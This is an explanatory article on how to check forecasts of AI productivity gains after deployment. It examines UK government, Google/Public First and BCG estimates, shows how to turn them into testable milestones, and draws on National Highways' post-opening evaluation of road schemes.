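# Checking promised productivity gains from AI after deployment

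## What was promised, and what an after-the-fact check is

Since late 2022, governments, technology companies and consultancies have published many forecasts of how much artificial intelligence will raise productivity, the amount people produce with the time and equipment they have. Most concern generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. Ministers cite the forecasts when they fund computing centres and training schemes, and suppliers cite them when they sell software. An after-the-fact check compares such a forecast with what happened once people were using the system. Transport economists have long done this for roads and railways by counting the traffic after they open. Checks on AI are newer, and so far they are mostly field studies in single firms and public bodies.

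Evaluators use *ex ante* to mean before the decision and *ex post* to mean after the thing is in use. They use "promoter" for a person or body that puts forward a forecast and has an interest in the project going ahead. The word implies no bad faith.

### The claims and who paid for them

On 13 January 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, accepted all 50 recommendations of a plan for AI that the technology investor Matt Clifford had written for the government. The government's press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that "if AI is fully embraced" it could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. The government added that these gains could be worth "up to an average £47 billion" a year over a decade.

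The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2024) gave a range, which Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024) reported as 0.9 to 1.5 per cent a year for Britain and 0.1 to 0.8 per cent for the world economy. The government quoted the top of the British range. The IMF's country economists were more reserved. In July 2024 they listed a bigger-than-expected payoff from AI among the surprises that might lift British growth, and wrote that "high uncertainty" remained about its effect on productivity.

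The £47 billion appears to be the average increase in annual output from one year to the next, not the total extra output in any one year. British output in 2024 was about £2.6 trillion, and 1.5 per cent of that is £39 billion. That sum rises as the economy grows, so it could average £47 billion over a decade. On this reading, the economy would be about £470 billion a year larger after ten years.

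Clifford himself used a different figure, writing in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. The sentence introduces three recommendations for speeding up adoption in private firms. He cited *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), a report Google commissioned from the consultancy Public First. The report also set out what Google wanted from government, including a National Skills Service, more public money for research and a publicly accessible research cloud. Public First states that Google supplied no extra data and does not endorse the estimates, though the head of Google's British business repeated the £400 billion in her foreword. In *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), Google said the sum could arrive "under the right conditions", a qualification Clifford left out.

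The same executive, Debbie Weinstein, by then president of Google in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, later issued what she described as a "call to arms". According to Morningstar's *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns*, the company said that only half of the £400 billion would materialise unless more people used the tools, since two-thirds of British workers had never used generative AI in their jobs. This supported the case for workplace training, which Google helps to provide. The UK government's October 2025 announcement of new skills tools, *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*, used the figure in its headline and included an endorsement from Google's director of public affairs.

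The public-sector figures come from a small group of organisations. *Generative AI could save UK's public sector up to £38 billion*, by the consultancy Public First for Google Cloud, Google's business computing arm, uses modelling and a poll of 415 public administration workers to estimate that the saving could reach £38 billion a year by 2030. Public First's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, produced for Microsoft, puts the public-sector saving by 2030 at just over £12 billion a year, less than a third as much, and the gain to the whole economy at £550 billion by 2035. It also argues for faster planning approval and power connections for data centres. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, gave the incoming government a third estimate five days after the general election of July 2024. Its *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024)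 puts the saving at £41 billion a year, or £37 billion after running costs, close to the government's own figure of £45 billion.

In 2026 the consultancy BCG also estimated a gain of about £400 billion for Britain, from broad use of off-the-shelf tools, but its figure measures something different from Public First's. BCG's covers a whole decade and goes with an extra 0.3 points of productivity growth a year, so it appears to be ten years of extra output added together. Public First's £400 billion is an amount for a single year, which it equated with 2.6 per cent a year.

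### One office, before and after

Suppose a firm of ten surveyors inspects houses for buyers. Together they work 400 hours a week and sell 100 reports. The reports are the firm's *output*, and its *labour productivity* is output per hour worked, here a quarter of a report an hour. A software company offers the firm an AI drafting tool and forecasts, before deployment (*ex ante*), that the same staff will produce 120 reports a week.

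Before anyone uses the tool, the manager spends some months recording reports and hours. That record is the *baseline*. A year later the surveyors are selling 112 reports a week. This is the *outturn*, which the manager can know only ex post. It is 12 reports above the baseline, against a promised gain of 20, but the tool may not have caused the whole increase. Suppose mortgage rates fell during the year, more people bought houses, and similar firms without the tool went from 100 reports a week to 108. Then 108 is the best available estimate of the *counterfactual*, what the firm would have sold without the tool. By that estimate, the tool's effect is 4 reports a week, a fifth of the forecast. The manager can count the baseline and the outturn but has to infer the counterfactual, and most arguments about whether a technology worked are about that inference.

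The firm also pays for the tool. If staff make up four-fifths of its costs, and the subscription and some faster computers raise the remaining fifth by a tenth, all inputs together rise by 2 per cent. Hours did not change, so labour productivity is nearly 4 per cent higher than it would have been. *Total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital together, is up by a little under 2 per cent.

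This distinction affects how to read the IMF's numbers. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), an IMF staff paper, cites an estimate that AI could raise British TFP by 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year in the medium term. The 2025 press release used only the word "productivity". In standard growth models, a lasting rise in TFP attracts further investment, so labour productivity eventually rises by about one and a half times as much as TFP. With that adjustment, the top of the newer range is about 0.75 per cent a year, still below the 0.9 per cent at the bottom of the 2024 range. Both ranges are forecasts, and the studies behind them disagree widely. Bellon and colleagues found estimates of the TFP gain over a decade ranging from below 1 per cent to 35 per cent.

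### Time saved, output and growth

Suppose the drafting tool cuts the writing of a report from two hours to one. A report takes four hours in all, including travel and inspection, so the tool saves a quarter of the surveyors' time. If every saved hour went into new reports, the firm would sell 133 a week. In the example, it sells only 4 more than it would have without the tool. Surveyors spend part of the saved time checking the drafts and part on inspections they used to rush, and demand limits how many reports the firm can sell. The 4 extra customers may also have come from a competitor, in which case those sales add nothing to the national economy. The economy grows only if firms as a whole produce more, or if the people whose time the tool frees produce something else of value.

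In the same year, one tool can halve drafting time, raise one firm's output by 4 per cent and make no measurable difference to national output. Researchers find a similar spread in practice. Bellon and colleagues cite studies in which AI raised productivity on particular tasks by 15 to 55 per cent, but they put the gain for the British economy at a fraction of one per cent a year.

Promoters often conflate the three. Public First's *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity* describes short training sessions for teachers, union members and employees of small businesses, who saved time equivalent to 122 hours a year, or between two and three hours a week. That result is about tasks in small pilots, but the report presents it alongside a forecast of £400 billion for the nation. In the action plan, Clifford wrote that AI assistants free up to 20 per cent of an employee's time and that AI can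 cut the time to produce some professional documents by 20 to 80 per cent. His footnotes cite "Business leader interviews, August 2024" for both claims. Even if the interviewees were right about their own offices, they were describing time saved, and someone would still have to check whether those offices then produced more.

### Work that has no price

A private firm's sales give a rough value for what it produces, since buyers would not pay £450 for a survey they thought worth less. Nobody buys the work of a council officer who assesses applications from homeless families. If she goes from ten assessments a week to twelve, her output has risen by a fifth only if the assessments are as good as before. A tool that produced fast, wrong refusals would raise the count and look like a success. National statisticians work around the missing prices by counting activities, such as operations or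 pupils taught, and weighting each by what it costs to provide. For some services, including defence, they have generally valued output at whatever the government spends, so measured productivity in those services cannot rise even if software helps staff do more.

Promoters of public-sector AI speak of savings, but their estimates begin with time. The Tony Blair Institute calculated that AI could free a fifth of public-sector workers' hours. It lowered this to a sixth by excluding 2.3 million people in understaffed professions, such as nurses, doctors and science teachers, because they would use the time to work less unpaid overtime and do their jobs better. The remaining hours would save £41 billion only if ministers cut the workforce to match, by about a million people, and the institute says they could instead use the time to improve services. Public First expressed its own £38 billion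 estimate as an extra 3.7 million GP appointments, a 16 per cent rise in the ratio of teachers to pupils and the equivalent of 160,000 police officers. An evaluator could count all of these, but would first need to know which ones the government intended, because hours that a department neither turns into spending cuts nor assigns to other work don't appear in its accounts.

### Why few people go back

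A forecast is most useful to the people promoting it when the decision is made. It helps a minister get money from the Treasury, a supplier win a contract or a consultancy attract its next client, and none of them gains much from learning five years later that the number was wrong. Checking the forecast costs money, and somebody must plan the check before deployment, when everyone involved is busy preparing for it. Time pressure was also a factor in this case, as the government told the UK Parliament in its statement launching the plan that Britain had a "narrow window" and must act "before it is too late".

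Those who make promises may also not stay in their posts. By September 2026 Starmer had left office and, as Koopman reported in *'Resilience or reliance'* (2026), British technology executives were urging Andy Burnham to commit more than £20 billion to AI infrastructure. An older forecast is also due in 2030, the year for which Clifford promised £400 billion. Policy@Manchester's *artificial intelligence and the public interest* (2017) records that the government of the day expected AI to add 10 per cent, or £232 billion, to GDP by then.

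In October 2026 Ben Spencer, the Conservative opposition's spokesman on AI, asked what evidence supported the £400 billion figure. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that it came from the report for Google (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He also gave a newer government estimate of £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with a central case of £120 billion, and called these numbers "hugely uncertain". Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* that he did not withdraw the older figure. Both figures are forecasts, and neither side mentioned any measured result.

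The newer estimate had appeared in January in the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), where officials showed how they calculated it and promised to update it as evidence emerges. That is better practice than a footnote to a sponsor's report. But when the government announced the training scheme the document explains, it gave the public only the top of the range, "up to £140 billion", much as it had done with the IMF's 1.5 points.

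Checking a forecast does not by itself settle whether the decision was a good one. Clifford called AI "a crucial asymmetric bet" because he thought the risks of investing too little were much greater than the risks of investing too much, even if progress slowed. A government that accepts this could be right to adopt his plan even if every number in it is wrong, just as the surveyors might do well to buy a tool that brings them 4 extra reports instead of 20. But if the case for the plan was the bet, the £400 billion was not part of that case, and somebody still needs to test the sums that ministers went on quoting to employers and to Parliament.

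## Writing the claim as a forecast that can fail

A forecast can turn out wrong only if it specifies something that someone can later measure. "£1 trillion for the UK economy" does not yet do that. *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Depends on Getting Adoption Right* (Ruparel, Rulf and colleagues, 2026), a BCG paper, estimates that tools built into the way firms work could raise BCG's £400 billion estimate for off-the-shelf tools to about £1 trillion. BCG also published its calculation, and many headline forecasts for AI come from similar ones, so this one is worth examining in detail.

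BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* warns that its result "is not a GDP forecast". The result is an estimate of what Britain could gain if firms take up AI as fast as they took up the internet and workers achieve the gains recorded in trials. A conditional claim like this is hard to refute, because if the gains don't appear, its promoter can say the conditions were never met. Testing the conditions and the predicted gains separately avoids this problem.

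### From one sector to the whole economy

BCG divides the economy into 19 sectors and estimates how much TFP will rise in each:

TFP gain = uplift × exposure × change in adoption

*Uplift* is how much more a worker produces when she uses AI on tasks it can help with. *Exposure* is the share of the sector's work that AI could affect, which BCG bases on the International Labour Organization's scores for each occupation. *Adoption* is the share of firms using AI. Only the change in adoption counts, because firms that already use AI have already made their gains.

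Suppose AI could affect 30 per cent of the work and the uplift is 15 per cent, BCG's default for sectors where it has no good evidence. BCG expects adoption to rise from 8 per cent of firms in 2026 to about 76 per cent in 2036, an increase of 68 percentage points. The gain in total factor productivity over the decade would then be 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.0306, or about 3.1 per cent.

BCG calculates the national figure by adding up the sectors' gains, weighting each by the sector's share of value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. This method relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If firms already use workers and equipment about as well as they can, a small improvement in one sector raises national TFP by the size of the improvement times the sector's weight. For example, a sector with a tenth of value added that becomes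 5 per cent more productive adds half a per cent. Workers and capital may move between sectors afterwards, but that adds little, since in such an economy they were worth about as much where they were. The theorem is exact only for small changes. BCG also holds the weights fixed for ten years, although a sector that becomes much more productive may cut its prices and end up with a smaller share.

If every sector looked like the example, national TFP would rise by 3.1 per cent. BCG then divides by the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, to allow for the extra investment that higher TFP attracts. Using a share of 0.57, it gets a rise in labour productivity of 5.4 per cent (0.0306 ÷ 0.57), or about half a point a year. With the conventional share of about two-thirds, the rise would be 4.6 per cent. BCG prefers 0.57 because the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated it for tasks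 that AI can affect, but it applies the number to the whole economy.

### The choices inside the uplift

BCG's team reviewed more than 175 sources, some of them the firm's own client work, and averaged the 90 results it found credible. Where a source gave a range, the team used the upper limit, so a study reporting gains of 5 to 25 per cent would enter the average as 25. The default of 15 per cent is the mean of 15 results that range from 2.5 to 45.9 per cent. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, any error in the uplift changes the result by the same proportion. With an uplift of 10 per cent instead of 15, the example gives 3.6 per cent for labour productivity instead of 5.4.

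BCG also counts each hour saved as an equal gain in TFP, assuming that workers put the time to productive use in the same job. The surveyors in the earlier example did not manage this, and field studies are needed to show whether real firms do. Even if they do, there is a difficulty, because labour is only part of a task's cost. If AI saves 15 per cent of the labour, and labour is 57 per cent of the cost, the task becomes 8.6 per cent cheaper, and that is the TFP gain. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD defend the more generous treatment, which BCG shares, in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025). They argue that someone who finishes sooner also frees a computer and some office space. That is reasonable if the firm has another use for them. If it doesn't, the labour productivity gain in the example drops from 5.4 to 3.1 per cent.

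Ruparel and colleagues call their estimates "relatively conservative" because they allow for no improvement in AI after today's tools. That description is fair, since a finished trial describes software that suppliers may since have replaced, and the team says its modest figure for coding leaves out most of the advances made since the start of 2026. This bias works in the opposite direction to the upper-limit rule. How far the two cancel out is unknown, which is another reason to measure the uplift again later.

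Anyone trying to reproduce the £400 billion would also need to know what it includes. The International Labour Organization sorts exposed occupations into four tiers. Ruparel and colleagues write that the estimate for off-the-shelf tools covers the top three, but the method note restricts it to the top two. Someone should ask BCG before 2036 which tiers the estimate covers.

### Why the models disagree

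BCG and the OECD economists both built on Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which gives a far lower estimate than theirs. Acemoglu counted about a fifth of work as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of that work within ten years. He estimated a cost saving of about 14 per cent on those tasks, after scaling down the time savings as just described. Multiplying the three figures gives a TFP gain of roughly 0.7 per cent over a decade.

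Filippucci and colleagues used an uplift of 30 per cent, the average of the three most precisely estimated effects in the trials. They projected that AI would raise annual labour productivity growth in Britain and the United States by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. The low end assumes that AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, reaching about 30 per cent of firms by 2034. The high end assumes that it spreads as quickly as mobile phones did, reaching about 60 per cent, and that additional software extends what the 2023 models could do.

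The table puts all of these in the same form. The OECD rows are approximate because they are back-calculated from the published growth rates, assuming that adoption started at about 5 per cent and that labour productivity rises one and a half times as much as TFP.

| Model | Uplift × exposure | Change in adoption | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.9% | 23 points | 0.7% |
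| BCG, off-the-shelf tools | 2.5% | 68 points | 1.7% |
| OECD, slow adoption | 11% | 25 points | 2.7% |
| OECD, fast adoption | 16% | 55 points | 8.7% |

Adoption explains the whole gap between Acemoglu and BCG's lower estimate. They nearly agree on what AI does for the people who use it, but BCG expects three times as much of the exposed work to be done with it. The OECD's slow scenario has almost the same adoption as Acemoglu's, but twice the uplift and nearly twice the exposure. Exposure alone can change a forecast considerably. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, follows Acemoglu's method in several steps but treats 40 per cent of labour income as exposed to AI, almost double his share.

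Exposure is a judgement about what software could do, so nobody observes it directly. A statistical office can count adoption, and BCG's model gives a value for it in every year.

### A milestone for 2029

BCG assumes that adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few firms remain to join:

adoption = 0.908 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.399 × (t − m)))

Here t is the number of years since 2026 and m is the point at which adoption grows fastest. The ceiling of 90.8 per cent and the steepness of 0.399 come from the spread of the internet in Britain. BCG gives only a rough date for m, around 2031 or 2032, but the adoption rate of 0.08 in 2026 determines it. Since t is zero in that year, 1 + e^(0.399m) must equal 0.908 ÷ 0.08, or 11.35. That makes e^(0.399m) 10.35, 0.399m 2.337, and m 5.86 years, towards the end of 2031.

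For 2029, t is 3. The exponent is −0.399 × (3 − 5.86) = 1.14, and e^1.14 is 3.13, so adoption is 0.908 ÷ (1 + 3.13), or 22 per cent. That is 14 points above the start, about a fifth of the full 68-point rise. BCG scales each year's gain by that fraction, so the same share of the benefit should have arrived by then.

| Year | Firms using AI | Share of the full gain | Labour productivity gain in the worked example |
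|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 16% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 2029 | 22% | 21% | 1.1% |
| 2030 | 29% | 31% | 1.7% |
| 2032 | 47% | 57% | 3.0% |
| 2034 | 64% | 82% | 4.4% |
| 2036 | 76% | 100% | 5.4% |

Like the £400 billion, the £1 trillion is ten years of extra output added together. On this curve, the shares of the full annual gain reached in each year from 2027 to 2036 add up to about 5.1, so the extra output in 2036 alone is about £195 billion. Only about £73 billion would have appeared by the end of 2029, and more than half of the total would come in the last three years. A government could check progress much sooner by counting adopters in 2029 than by waiting for the extra output.

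BCG describes the curve as a central case and gives no margin of error, so whoever checks the forecast has to set one in advance. One sensible threshold for 2029 is 16 per cent, the curve's value for 2028. A lower figure would put Britain more than a year behind the forecast after only three years. A figure of 22 per cent would confirm only the adoption part of the model, so the uplift needs a separate test on the firms that adopted.

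### What counts as using AI

The 8 per cent at the start of the curve is the share of businesses that process data with machine learning, according to a March 2026 survey by the Office for National Statistics. In the same survey, about 35 per cent of firms used AI of some kind. Ruparel and colleagues also quote a Microsoft estimate that 42 per cent of the British population use AI, and a BCG survey in which 75 per cent of frontline workers say they do. All four figures are for the same country at about the same time.

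Any adoption milestone can be misjudged if the forecast and the later check define adoption differently. Measured by "any use", Britain passed the 2029 target three years early. A minister could use that broad figure to claim that a forecast based on a narrower measure had been beaten, and a critic could use a narrow figure to claim that a forecast based on the broad measure had failed.

The definition of adoption also changes the forecast. BCG chose the narrow figure of 8 per cent because it thinks machine learning in a firm's operations is closer to what raises productivity. That may be right for the £1 trillion, which depends on specialised tools. The narrow figure fits the £400 billion badly, because those gains come from general assistants for writing and simple coding, which many firms in the 35 per cent already have. If the example started at 35 per cent instead of 8, adoption would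 rise by only 41 points, and the labour productivity gain would be 3.2 per cent, not 5.4.

A count of firms is also a poor measure of how many people use AI. Ruparel and colleagues report that 77 per cent of firms using AI said fewer than half their staff used it. The formula has no term for this, so a firm where three people out of fifty use a chatbot counts the same as one where everybody does. Sixty per cent of firms with 10 to 49 employees use no AI, against 33 per cent of those with more than 250, so a survey that weights firms by employment will give a higher figure than one that counts each firm once.

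Filippucci and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by counting only firms that use AI regularly in their core business. But British statistics were not comparable with those of most other G7 countries, so the researchers estimated the British figure from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. Because that figure was never measured, nobody can repeat the measurement in 2034. A milestone needs an existing survey question that will be repeated in the same words to the same kinds of firm.

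### The £45 billion

The government's figure for its own services is harder to check. The figure, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's (DSIT) *State of digital government review* (2025), covers yearly savings and productivity benefits across the public sector. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the review gave no breakdown. The only source cited beside the number was a parliamentary briefing on the fall in public-sector productivity.

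A ministerial answer in April 2025, on Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) page, attributed £36 billion of the projected savings to automating routine tasks, £4 billion to moving services online and £6 billion to reducing fraud. These add up to £46 billion, slightly more than the headline £45 billion. The same month, the minister Feryal Clark wrote to the committee about the method. According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, officials had analysed central government, the NHS and the police and scaled the result up to the whole public sector. Clark called the £36 billion a conservative estimate and gave £72 billion as the upper one, but set no date for the savings.

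The committee then asked for more, and at the hearing in October 2025 its chair, Chi Onwurah, said the department had told MPs that the method assumed 100 per cent of routine tasks could be automated. She asked Davies whether he agreed. "I do not know what a routine task is," he replied, adding that he was not sure the government knew either. The technology site Fudzilla quoted a longer version of the department's answer, which also assumed that 10 per cent of non-routine tasks could be automated. The 10 per cent figure does not appear in the hearing transcript.

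This is the task-based formula again, with two of its three terms set at their maximum. Exposure is the routine share of the work plus a tenth of the rest, and the calculation assumes that the software does all the exposed work and that every public body uses it. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reported, from documents obtained by Politico, that officials considered 62 per cent of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior grade, to be routine. Adding a tenth of the remaining 38 per cent gives about 66 per cent, so two-thirds of the job would disappear. If the tools instead removed half the time spent on such tasks, and 70 per cent of public bodies used them, the £36 billion would become £12.6 billion. Those two percentages are illustrations, but any realistic values would lower the total.

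The Government Digital Service, which runs the government's shared online services, has since published a more detailed estimate. Its *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) put the potential gains in the civil service at £6.3 billion a year, after analysts used a language model to score 1.5 million tasks from 200,000 job descriptions. The analysts separated £1.1 billion of cost reductions from £5.2 billion of productivity gains, which is an improvement on a single total. But they equate the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which values a civil servant's time at £1,000 an hour. They may have meant 5.2 million hours a week, which would give a believable £19 an hour, but they do not say so. If the figure is weekly, an evaluator who used it as the annual target would be out by a factor of about fifty. The framework covers how departments can make an economic case for digital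 projects, but expressly leaves out how to track the benefits afterwards.

It is also unclear how much of the £45 billion would be cash savings. Davies told the committee that cash savings on that scale would need large cuts in staff or investment, though better services worth £45 billion might be more achievable. Departments' own efficiency plans, published with the 2025 spending review, came to £8 billion or £9 billion. When an MP asked why the review had left out the larger figure, the Treasury minister Darren Jones called it a long-term estimate of potential benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) record. Four months later another minister, Ian Murray, was still citing "£45 billion-worth of efficiency savings" to MPs, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) for November.

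Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, told the committee in March 2025 that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She did not expect anyone ever to announce that the £45 billion had been achieved. The committee's June 2026 report treated the figure as unsupported hype, according to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026). By August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was breaking up the department that produced the figure (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

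### A form to fill in

Before a system goes into use, the person who will check it should write down seven things and ask the promoter to agree to them. The form below covers the two claims, using the £1 trillion version of BCG's claim, which implies about 8 per cent more output per hour by 2036.

| | BCG's £1 trillion | The government's £45 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Output per hour worked | Savings and productivity benefits, with cash and staff time mixed |
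| Unit | Per cent: about 1.6 in 2029 and 8 in 2036 | Pounds a year |
| Population | Firms in all 19 sectors of the UK economy | The whole public sector, scaled up from part of it |
| Baseline date | March 2026, with 8% of firms processing data by machine learning | No year in the April 2025 answer to Parliament |
| Due date | 2036, with a milestone in 2029 | "Over the long term" |
| Comparison | Britain with AI use held at its March 2026 level | Services as they run now, without full digitisation |
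| Result that would refute it | Adoption below 16% in 2029 on the same survey question, or adopting firms gaining less than half the uplift BCG gave their sector | None, while there is no due date |

The thresholds in the last row are a checker's proposals. BCG might reasonably ask for different ones, but it should do so before 2029, when the survey results come in.

The £1.1 billion of civil service cost reductions would be the easiest part of the public-sector claim to turn into a testable forecast. A minister could promise that by March 2030 departments will spend £1.1 billion a year less on the posts in the analysis than they did in 2025–26, after allowing for pay rises and leaving out posts cut for other reasons. The minister would also need to say that the forecast will have failed if the saving is less than, for example, £600 million.

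## How roads and railways are checked after they open

National Highways, the state-owned company that runs England's motorways and main A-roads, has checked its large schemes against their business cases since 2002 through a programme called Post-Opening Project Evaluation (POPE). Its *Major Enhancements evaluation approach* (2026) sets out the current method. *Ex-post evaluation of major infrastructure projects* (De Jong, Vignetti and Pancotti, 2020) gives Norway and the United Kingdom as examples of countries with a system in place, and describes such checks as infrequent elsewhere.

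### Before construction

While a road is still being proposed, its project team records every expected effect, good or bad, in a *benefits register*. The business case summarizes the register in an *appraisal summary table* for the people who decide whether to build the road. Evaluators later work through the same table, so a promoter can't leave out a benefit that failed to appear.

The project team then writes a *benefits realisation and evaluation plan*, which sets the locations and routes to measure and lists the concerns of local people and organisations. A different team at National Highways carries out the study. Every study covers traffic, journey times, safety, the environment and value for money. The company is still piloting a standard method for measuring effects on the wider economy.

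Evaluators collect the baseline before construction starts. They use road sensors to count vehicles in a "neutral" month, one with little seasonal distortion, and satnav records to measure journey times for the same parts of the day as the forecast. Collisions vary so much by chance that evaluators want at least three years of police reports. National Highways' *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) factsheet* lists missing "before" data and baselines measured by a different method among the reasons some studies could not determine whether journeys became faster.

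The baseline also needs to predate the changes a project brings. Nicolaisen's *Ex post evaluation and relevance to decision-making* shows a street where a light-rail line opened in 2019. The street was untouched in 2009, but by 2014 it had bus lanes, less room for cars and gaps where buildings had stood. The baseline for the line's economic effects was 2014, so anything that drivers and residents lost between 2009 and 2014 was not counted.

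### With the road and without it

The evaluators use wider trends to estimate what would have happened without the new road. For traffic volumes, they use the Department for Transport's figures for the same type of road in the same region. They then estimate the journey time on the old road from standard curves relating traffic to speed. For collisions, they apply the background trend, because collisions have fallen across Britain since the late 1990s even as traffic grew. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute part of that national decline to every new road.

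The main check compares a project's forecast effect with its actual effect. The forecast effect is the difference between the forecasts with and without the project. The actual effect is the difference between what happened after opening and an estimate of what would have happened without the project. Suppose planners widen a road on which the morning journey took 26 minutes before construction. The actual time saving is measured against an estimate of how long the journey would take now if the road had not been widened, which may no longer be 26 minutes.

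| Morning journey | Forecast | After opening |
|---|---|---|
| Without the project | 30 minutes | 27 minutes (counterfactual) |
| With the project | 22 minutes | 23 minutes (outturn) |
| Saving | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |

The road saved 4 minutes, half of what was promised. The forecast would have looked accurate to someone who checked only the journey time after opening, which was 23 minutes against a forecast of 22. A before-and-after comparison would have shown a saving of only 3 minutes, because it would have missed the minute by which the old road would have slowed in the meantime.

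Splitting the comparison this way also helps explain the miss. Three of the four missing minutes are in the "without" row, because the planners expected growing traffic to slow the old road far more than it probably would have. National Highways interprets such a gap as a sign that planners misjudged background traffic, perhaps because of a recession or the pandemic. The other minute comes from the scheme itself, which may, for example, have failed to relieve congestion. Many schemes due for evaluation in 2026 relied on national traffic forecasts that have been out of date since 2022, so misses in the "without" row will probably remain common.

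The 27 minutes is still an estimate. If the old road would have slowed to 29 minutes, the project saved 6 minutes. Any error in the counterfactual produces an equal error in the estimated saving.

Forecasts rarely cover the year of the study, either. Traffic reports generally give figures for the opening year and for 15 years later, so evaluators draw a straight line between the two. If planners expected 20,000 vehicles a day at opening and 26,000 15 years later, the forecast for three years after opening is 21,200.

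### From three years to sixty

To compare a saving of 4 minutes with the cost of the road, evaluators have to add up the time saved and convert it into money. Suppose 20,000 vehicles a day would have used the old road and 22,000 use the widened one. The 20,000 gain the full 4 minutes each. The other 2,000 count for half as much, under a convention called the *rule of a half*. Some of those drivers would have switched to the road for a saving of a few seconds and others only for nearly the whole 4 minutes, so on average they gain about 2. The total is 84,000 minutes, or 1,400 hours a day. If the planners had forecast a saving of 8 minutes, and traffic of 24,000 vehicles a day without the project and 27,000 with it, the expected total was 3,400 hours. By this measure the road delivered 41 per cent of the forecast, because it saved less time per vehicle for fewer vehicles.

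At £20 an hour and 250 working days a year, 1,400 hours a day are worth £7 million a year. The business case usually counts benefits over 60 years, but the evaluators have seen only three years of them. They use a decision tree to choose one of three methods for extending the result. All three involve *discounting*, which gives a benefit less value the further in the future it falls. The table uses a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year and assumes the road cost £200 million and the planners forecast £600 million of benefits. The last column is the *benefit-cost ratio*, the value of the benefits divided by the costs, both in today's money.

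| Method | Assumption about later years | Benefit over 60 years | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | The benefit stays at £7 million a year | £175 million | 0.9 |
| Capitalisation | The benefit grows with traffic, here by 1% a year | £215 million | 1.1 |
| Profile | The benefit follows the shape of the original forecast, at 41% of its size | £247 million | 1.2 |

Depending on the method, the same three years of data can make the road look like a loss or a modest success, but all three methods suggest that the forecast ratio of 3.0 was much too high. Even with the discount method, the first three years supply only about 11 per cent of the total benefit. The rest is a new forecast, though a better one than the original because it starts from actual traffic.

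National Highways assumes that changes in the first three years are a fair guide to the long-term benefits. This can understate the benefits of schemes that need traffic to grow before they reach their full value, and overstate them where traffic growth later uses up the time saved. The European Commission's *Ex post evaluation of major projects in transport* (2020) reports that this growth used up the time saved on the Málaga bypass. National Highways' evaluators use the actual construction cost but do not monitor longer-term maintenance, so part of the cost also remains a forecast.

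### How the English method changed

The company, called Highways England until 2021, used to study each scheme one year and five years after opening, as its *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) of Major Schemes* describes. It now does a single study after three years. One year often gave too little data for firm conclusions, and five years was a long time to wait for them. Reports from the old timetable are still coming out. The *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance* by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates the company, counts 16 evaluations published in 2025–26, 11 of them five-year studies.

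The older reports are less reliable because the evaluators introduced explicit counterfactuals only in 2023 for journey times and in 2024 for traffic volumes. Until then, they compared conditions before and after the road opened and, for traffic volumes, discussed what else might have changed. In the example, the older method would have shown a saving of 3 minutes instead of 4. If a recession had reduced traffic, the older method would have overstated the saving by counting the time drivers gained from lighter traffic as a benefit of the widening.

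The company publishes each finished study on its website unless its internal quality check rates the analysis "red" for low confidence. Staff also enter the main results in a database and occasionally analyse many schemes together. Highways England's *POPE Meta Insight Paper 2019* (2019) covered 85 schemes that opened between 2002 and 2014. All of those evaluations were done before the company used explicit counterfactuals for traffic and journey times, so the combined findings rely on the weaker comparison.

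Pooling is possible because every study follows the same method. The Department for Transport tried to pool results from 36 council-run schemes, worth £1.96 billion, in its *Local Authority Major Schemes Meta-evaluation report 2025* (2025). The councils had used different methods and some had skipped whole topics, which limited what the department could compare.

### Brussels and Paris

The European Commission, which helps pay for transport projects in poorer regions, focuses more on what a project turned out to be worth than on whether the forecast was right. For its 2020 evaluation, consultants studied ten projects that had been open for at least five years, including a bridge in Greece and a tramway in Le Havre. They interviewed 245 people and recalculated the costs and benefits, using the same values in every country.

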